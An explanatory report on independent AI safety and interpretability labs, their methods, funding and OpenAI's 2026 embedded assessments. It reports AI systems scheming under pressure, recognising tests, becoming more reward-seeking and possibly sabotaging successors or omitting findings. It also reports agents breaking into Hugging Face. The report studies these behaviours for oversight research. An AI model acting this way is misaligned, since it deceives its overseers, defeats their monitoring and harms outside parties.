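Several leaders of Timaeus, including Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, have helped found Resolution, a larger non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates its founding to June. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to automate much of its research. Its founders don't expect singular learning theory to be sufficient. They think it might show when to intervene in training, but that other research has to determine what behaviour to aim for.

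### The shape of a belief

Simplex starts from computational mechanics, a part of physics concerned with which features of the past help to predict the future. Its founders, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, use it to predict what a network's activations should look like before anyone examines them. Most interpretability researchers collect activations first and then look for patterns.

Imagine a machine with three hidden states that prints one letter at a time. In the first state it prints A 80 percent of the time and B or C 10 percent each, and the other two states favour B and C in the same way. After each letter it stays in its state with a probability of 80 percent or moves to one of the others, with 10 percent for each. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters can work out how likely each state is:

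| Letters seen | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.660 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| A, then B | 0.311 | 0.535 | 0.154 |
| B, then A | 0.535 | 0.311 | 0.154 |

Each row is a belief whose three numbers add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner of the triangle stands for certainty about one state. Researchers call a machine like this a hidden Markov model. For a three-state model called Mess3, the beliefs that an ideal observer could reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

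The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next letter in strings from such machines, like "ABABCAB", without giving it any information about the hidden states (Simplex, 2025). They then looked for a linear map from the residual stream to the ideal observer's beliefs. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) reports that they found the fractal in a flat slice of the activations. The paper also shows the fractal emerging over the course of training, so the linear map can't have produced the pattern by itself.

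Predicting a sequence well often takes more than knowing the odds for the next letter. If a machine repeats AAB forever, the next letter is A at two of the three points in the cycle, but an observer has to know which of the two it is to predict the letter after that. The transformers in the experiment likewise stored more than they needed to predict the next letter, even though they were scored only on that prediction during training.

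The beliefs reach their final form in stages. *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, by Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, reports that in simple settings the fractals partway through the network differ from the ideal observer's but are closely related to them. An ideal observer updates its belief one letter at a time, whereas attention combines information from all the earlier letters at once. The researchers derived the intermediate shapes from this constraint, which makes the theory more convincing because it now predicts how a real network departs from the ideal.

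Riechers and Shai told Astera, a science foundation, that without understanding the geometry of activations people are largely blind to an AI system's intentions. They hope a theory connecting training data, internal structure and behaviour would reveal when a model's beliefs don't match its output. Simplex also plans to develop rigorous benchmarks for AI safety. These benchmarks could be its most immediate contribution, because researchers who know the machine that produced the data also know what the network should contain, which they don't know when they test SAEs on real models.

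It is much harder to see how to apply the theory to a chatbot, because nobody knows the hidden machine behind ordinary text, and that machine must be enormous. Beliefs about three states need two dimensions, so beliefs about 5,122 states need 5,121, one more than the residual stream of Qwen3-32B has. Any real language model must therefore compress its beliefs or split them into parts, and the theory would have to predict how. As late as April 2026, Levinson was still investigating, with support from Simplex, whether models trained on natural text develop anything like these shapes (*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). That year, Resolution's founders named Simplex among the theory groups that were expanding.

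### Estimating what a model will do without running it

ARC's researchers require an explanation of a network to let someone estimate what the network does at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would, for the same amount of computation.

One neuron is enough to show the difference. Give it two inputs, weights of 3 and 4 and a ReLU, and draw the inputs from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone who wants the neuron's average output could run it on 1,000 random inputs and take the mean, which would typically be off by about 0.09. Alternatively, they could notice that the weighted total also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The ReLU removes the negative half, so the average output is

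5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

This takes no runs at all. The person running samples would need 100 times as many to make the typical error ten times smaller.

The important cases for safety are rare ones. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when 30 independent features of its input are all present, each with a probability of one half. This would happen about once in a billion inputs, or roughly daily for a model that answers a billion requests a day. A tester would need about 3.2 billion random inputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who understood the mechanism could instead calculate the probability by raising one half to the 30th power.

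The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out this problem for a general model and a program that recognises catastrophes. Even a perfect recogniser would be of little use if testers had to wait for a catastrophe to turn up in random samples, so ARC wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the network's structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains the next step, which is to train the model until the estimated probability is acceptably small. Developers would then be training against a reading of the model's internals, a practice that critics of Goodfire warn against. ARC answers that the estimator must stay accurate even when training pushes the model to fool it, but it is unclear whether anyone can build such an estimator.

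ARC's researchers first tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from language models, and found that methods using the models' internals beat simple sampling. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, the team then turned to simpler networks and a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that for anything random sampling can estimate, some method that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

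The Alignment Research Center's latest paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron with random weights without running the network. It extends the one-neuron calculation through many layers by tracking statistics such as the mean and variance from each layer to the next. For wide networks, which have many neurons per layer, this was more accurate than sampling in theory and in practice.

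Heap and colleagues used a network with random weights as a control, because it hasn't learned anything. In a wide random layer, each total is the sum of many nearly independent numbers, so its distribution is close to a bell curve and a few statistics describe it well. Training makes the weights depend on one another, and an explanation of a trained model has to capture those dependencies. ARC calls the result for random networks an early step. No such method can yet predict from a leading model's weights how often it will solve a certain type of maths problem.

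*Returning to ARC* rests the lab's plan on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which most mathematicians and physicists assume about their own subjects. The second is that an explanation isn't much harder to find than the phenomenon. If training can find a clever model, a similar search might find an explanation of how it works. ARC's executive director, who returned to the post in 2026, thinks the second bet is more likely to fail than succeed, and gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

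Because a computer would find and use these explanations, they could be far longer than anything a person could read. This avoids Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection that no explanation short enough to keep in mind could be accurate. But people would have to trust the estimate without following the reasoning behind it. The director argues that the work is still worth doing because ARC's approach doesn't depend on the same assumptions as other safety research. Based on rough guesses, a few years of ARC's work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. If the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

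### AI systems that investigate other AI systems

Transluce takes a much less theoretical approach. Its founders want teams of AI agents to study models, since people can examine only a small part of one. At launch, it released a system that writes descriptions of neurons, an interface for searching and adjusting the described neurons, and an agent that looks for prompts that make a model behave in a specified way.

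Describing a neuron takes two language models, much as in the OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023. The first suggests several descriptions, and the second predicts the neuron's activations from each one, so that the system can keep the best. Suppose a neuron has these values on four words:

| | the | Paris | bridge | river | Correlation with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | |
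| Predicted from "bridges" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "things in a city" | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.46 |

The system would keep "bridges", although it misses the neuron's weak response to "river". A high score doesn't show what the model uses the neuron for.

Transluce's newer tools try to predict behaviour more directly. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train two networks together. An encoder turns a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder predicts the model's behaviour from that list alone. The list acts as a bottleneck. Anthropic's NLAs also have one, but they are trained to reconstruct the activations, not to predict behaviour. Predictive training is closer to what an auditor wants, but it can only use behaviour that the model actually shows, so a goal that the model never acts on would leave little for the decoder to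 learn from.

Docent analyses the transcripts of AI agents rather than looking inside the model. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as finding broken tasks and unexpected behaviour within minutes. 3Blue1Brown's recruiting page, *3b1b Talent*, gives an example involving two OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. Docent found that the newer model ran out of time on 49 percent of tasks, compared with 29 percent for the older one, and that nobody had told either model about the time limit. If a third of the extra time-outs would otherwise have been successes, they explain the whole difference, and the newer model may have been no worse at the tasks themselves.

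This is useful to anyone who relies on test scores, and it didn't require reading any activations. Transluce argues more broadly that such tools should improve as AI does, unlike methods that depend on human effort. Depending on AI is also the approach's main weakness. In AuditBench, an agent that had the right evidence from an SAE still asked the wrong questions and missed the flaw. A more capable investigator would make fewer mistakes like that, but if it had goals of its own, it could also leave things out of its reports. People need a way to check its conclusions, such as repeating the interventions it claims to have made.

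### Why Apollo Research turned to testing behaviour

Apollo Research once worked on much the same problems as the labs above. It published the first version of parameter decomposition in January 2025 and its deception probes a month later. In *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo now describes itself as a group that studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and tests models for it before release. The decomposition paper is the only item Apollo still lists under interpretability.

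Apollo doesn't give a reason for the change there, but the timing suggests it was because developers wanted behavioural tests, which could inform decisions about real models at once. In December 2024 Apollo had reported that several of six leading models could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. OpenAI had been using its tests since that August, beginning with GPT-4o. Parameter decomposition, by contrast, still worked only on toy networks. By June 2025 the main researchers on decomposition, including Sharkey and Braun, were publishing at Goodfire. It isn't clear whether their departure was a cause or a result of Apollo's change in priorities.

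Apollo has since become one of the most regular outside testers. By July 2026 it had contributed to 16 system cards, 12 of them for OpenAI. Like Goodfire and Transluce, it has agreed to work inside OpenAI. The most recent of the 16 cards covers GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo found no evidence that this model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with.

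Models increasingly recognise Apollo's tests. In May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark did so more often than any model Apollo had tested before. In February, Apollo had declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo also worked with OpenAI on a training method that made models scheme much less, but the researchers couldn't be sure how much of the improvement came from models noticing the test. Apollo, which moved furthest from interpretability, now faces the problem that white-box methods are supposed to solve.

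Apollo has so far responded by designing better experiments. In a July 2026 paper, it examined whether the drop in visible misbehaviour means models are becoming aligned or just better at doing what they think their graders will reward. It found that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models increases reward-seeking. Apollo also wants outsiders to assess whole training runs, since a test of the finished model may come too late.

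### Open models and meeting places

EleutherAI began by publishing data and models that other researchers needed. Hoogland and colleagues studied a small model trained on part of the Pile, EleutherAI's collection of text. Ji and colleagues and Heap and colleagues used EleutherAI's Pythia models. These are particularly valuable for studying training because EleutherAI released 154 versions of each model, saved at different points in the process. Commercial developers rarely release even the finished weights. EleutherAI also does interpretability research, including Paulo and Belrose's comparison of SAEs trained from different random starting values.

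FAR.AI brings these groups together. It runs the Alignment Workshop, where Filan interviewed Hoogland, and hosts the recording of ARC's talk on rare outputs. It has also done some of the research on training with model internals that Nanda cited when defending the practice.

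## Funding, access to models and independence

FAR.AI and the other non-profit labs rely mainly on grants. The grants are small compared with what investors have put into Goodfire, but donors, unlike investors, don't receive shares they can sell.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grantmaker funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. The call listed 21 research areas, including activation monitoring, benchmarks for interpretability and ARC's problem of estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals. The first application was 300 words long. Applicants didn't have to promise a product, but the call favoured work in the listed areas.

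The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, distributed about $34 million in 2025, mostly to organisations working on AI. A panel of evaluators estimates how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation, and a computer program then allocates each dollar where they estimate it would do the most good. Suppose an evaluator values the first $200,000 for one lab at 10 points per dollar and anything above that at 4, and values every dollar for a second lab at 6. Out of $500,000, the first lab gets $200,000 and the second gets $300,000. Labs can usually spend the money as they see fit, which suits a group doing theoretical research, whose plans may change after a single result.

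In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 projects, mainly at universities. That July, the UK government's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project with £15 million from public and private backers. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects. Researchers could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing time, to work on problems from the institute's published agenda.

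In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to a team at Northeastern University, led by David Bau, to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, equipment that other researchers can share. Like the foundation's other grantees, the team must report its progress every year and make its results public.

Prizes pay for results instead of plans. In 2022 ARC received 197 proposals for getting a model to report what it knows, and paid $274,000 for the best of them. Martian, which sells a router for language models, announced $1 million in prizes for interpretability in December 2025. A prize costs its sponsor little if nobody succeeds, but competitors must fund their own work, so prizes mostly attract people who already have a salary or a grant.

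The $160 million commitment to Resolution, which Pirate Wires reported in 2026, is larger than all these grants and prizes combined, so one backer's decision can change the field more than a year of open competitions.

Several of the donors also have ties to the developers whose models these labs study. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to the Alignment Project. I know of no case of a donor steering a grant to protect an investment. But a lab that published something embarrassing about Anthropic might have to apply for its next grant to a foundation whose founder invested in the company.

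### How people enter the field

Few universities teach mechanistic interpretability as a subject, so many people learn it on short programmes that the same donors support. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs courses of about a month in London. Participants build a transformer from scratch, find induction circuits in a small model, and train probes and sparse autoencoders. The exercises are free online, so people who don't get a place can still do them.

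MATS, which began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, is closer to an apprenticeship. It places each participant with an established researcher for about three months, pays a stipend and covers computing costs. Nanda, one of the mentors, has asked applicants to spend up to about 20 hours on a small research problem of their choosing and send him a write-up, which is better evidence of how they would do the job than a degree.

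This has brought people into the field quickly. It also gives a few mentors a lot of influence over what newcomers work on, and many of those mentors work for the large developers. When Nanda's team lost interest in SAEs, for example, some of his students presumably did too.

### Working on open models

A programme can teach someone to train a probe in a week, but training one requires a model's activations, and the owners of the most capable American models rarely let outsiders see them. Outsiders can repeat the prompt from Anthropic's odd-number experiment through its public interface, but they can't read the activations as the company's staff can. Most outside work therefore uses models whose weights are public, such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia.

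Some interpretability research requires more than a model's weights. Ai2 had published its data and training procedure as well as its model, so Goodfire could trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, then test targeted fixes and check that the model kept its broader improvements. With a model like Llama, whose training data is not public, researchers could have found the behaviour but not traced it to specific examples.

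Large open models are also expensive to run. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A common type of graphics processor holds 80 gigabytes, so a researcher would need at least 11 of them just to hold the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric keeps one copy of a model loaded for many users to share. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop using a programming library called NNsight, for example to save the activations at layer 20 or replace them with others. The library sends these instructions to the server, which carries them out while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked for. The activations for one token at one layer of the Llama model take up about 33 kilobytes.

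The researcher never holds the weights, so a developer could in principle offer the same service for a closed model. Developers would have reasons to hesitate, since someone who can change activations can also switch off a model's tendency to refuse, and enough activations might reveal something about the weights. Still, these risks are reasons to vet users and their experiments. The service shows that outsiders can study a model's internals without having a copy of the model.

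Neuronpedia, a website, makes features available in much the same way. It has a page for each of many millions of SAE entries, showing the proposed label, the passages that activate the entry most and the words it makes more likely. Visitors can search the labels or turn an entry up and see how the model's answers change. In 2024 the site hosted Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. DeepMind had used more than a fifth as much computing power on them as it took to train GPT-3, an amount few universities could have afforded. Neuronpedia also displays circuit-tracing graphs for open models. Its labels have all the weaknesses of automated labels, but anyone can check them against the evidence shown.

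Results on open models may also hold for closed ones, since the architectures are similar. But outsiders can't learn from open models whether a particular closed model has a hidden goal, or what its developer did about a warning during training.

### What outside testers saw before November 2026

Developers have let outsiders test closed models for years, usually by sending prompts. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI described such testing as a way to validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought, but on restrictive terms. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

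Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late. A model could do serious damage inside the company months before its release, for instance by sabotaging its successor. Some risks also depend more on the company than on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every use. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which arose so early in development that no test of a finished model could have caught it.

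After that attack, OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate on site. According to Mother Jones, they had two days at first and six in total. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose summaries were often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow. The three investigators had 18 working days between them, compared with about 500 for the six people Apollo now plans to have working full time for four months.

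### Three labs inside OpenAI

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work with its internal models and systems in "embedded assessments", evaluations in which outside researchers spend weeks or months inside a developer. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which the company accepted independent assessment of its safety controls.

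METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The other three labs have each done interpretability research, though Goodfire is the only one whose task here is to study a model's internals:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Test four claims about whether models work against their developer | Review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Monitor and debug training runs using model internals |
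| People and time | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks from early December | Interpretability researchers placed at OpenAI |
| Main readers | The public | The public and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI's researchers |
| Publications | Two reports | One report, covering released models only | Some findings as the work goes on |

Apollo Research is studying subversion, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as a model undermining its own alignment, its successors' alignment or the controls on them. The first report will cover the claim that training didn't reward subversion. The second will cover the claims that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't tried it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

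All four are claims that something is absent or would be noticed, so one clear counterexample would refute any one of them. Confirming one is much harder. If one of 20 training stages rewards subversion and Apollo sees a single stage chosen at random, it has a 5 percent chance of seeing the one that matters, however good its methods are.

Apollo may see code, datasets, and reasoning traces and rewards from reinforcement learning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. Apollo can also send prompts to versions of a model saved during training. But this access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has promised not to withhold it just because it looks bad.

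Transluce has the narrower job of judging whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released. They can read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, and Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

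Goodfire calls its part of the work model forensics. According to ITHome, its researchers will have access to internal signals during training and will look for problems that OpenAI's ordinary monitoring may miss. This is the closest any outside company has come to the access that interpretability needs, and it could show whether Goodfire's tools find anything useful in a leading model. Monitoring a training run doesn't require training on the model's internals, the practice Goodfire's critics had feared. But Goodfire also plans to help improve alignment, and the announcement doesn't rule out using the internal signals to change the training.

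### Auditors and contractors

An auditor checks a company's claims for outsiders who have to rely on them, and must tell the public if the findings are bad. A contractor works for the company and reports to it, so the company decides what to do about bad findings. Both can be honest and skilled, and a contractor may well do more to make a model safer, since the people who read its findings are the ones who can act on them.

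Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI closely resembles contract work, as the newsletter thezvi notes while welcoming the extra help. The work is primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will share some of what it learns publicly. Goodfire also has commercial reasons to keep OpenAI happy, since the two companies had discussed a takeover only months earlier. A harsh public verdict on OpenAI would look compromised too, because Goodfire's investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. These ties matter little if OpenAI just wants to find bugs, but they would matter if it cited Goodfire's work as independent evidence that a model was safe.

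Transluce is closer to an auditor. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and desks, and has editorial control over its report. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, and Transluce can say publicly if they affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also get the unredacted report. But OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends and decides on every request for more access.

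The biggest restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running one of these models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed similar behaviour in another, it would tell the committee but couldn't publish the finding. This is a strange gap in an assessment that followed from that incident, although the committee does at least have the power to act.

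Apollo has an auditor's duty to report but depends on OpenAI for much of the evidence. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this after finding the gap in the monitor's records. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

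Apollo calls its right to explain limits on what it can publish "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. This is an improvement on needing the legal team's approval for a blog post. Readers will at least know when evidence is missing from a report, although they still won't be able to judge that evidence for themselves.

A long relationship can also make an auditor less independent. Because Apollo worked with OpenAI on reducing scheming, it may now be assessing models that it helped to shape. It also needs OpenAI to invite it back. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help when people move between the two organizations but can't do much about an auditor's interest in keeping its access.

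### The September pledge

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics said the November terms fell well short of that pledge. Transluce agrees, and said in its announcement that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, described limits on the assessors' access to OpenAI in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and only two seemed to her to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts it, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks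 interviews matter because employees tell an evaluator what it has overlooked. That seems right to me, because an evaluator can request a document only if it knows the document exists, and people often find out from a casual remark.

Former employees were harsher in their criticism. OpenAI had recently fired three people who worked on safety, and according to thezvi, the stated reason concerned sharing information during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to when Altman had already promised far more. All three have a grievance against the company, but they also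 know better than most what it could show an outsider. Their dismissal may make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor, even when the conversation is allowed.

The scope attracted criticism as well. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is less expansive than what METR had proposed. METR had wanted to look into internal incidents, and in October it had said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, found METR's task extremely narrow but considered the collaborations reasonable as a first step. Mother Jones objects to the whole arrangement, because OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and has given each of them different terms. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

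OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a way to get statements about things they learn informally. These are fair answers to the complaint that the rules are rigid, but they don't address the complaint about the pledge, which Altman didn't make conditional on an industry standard. OpenAI has good reasons to limit what outsiders see, including model security and trade secrets, but it already had those reasons in September.

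The assessors at first defended the pilots as a beginning, and Apollo called its own an ambitious first step towards broader rights. By early December Apollo sounded less patient. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could still find a problem in that part of the training but could say very little about whether OpenAI's models are free of subversion.

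In September, before any of the agreements, Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the developer's decisions. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions, but they haven't settled the details.
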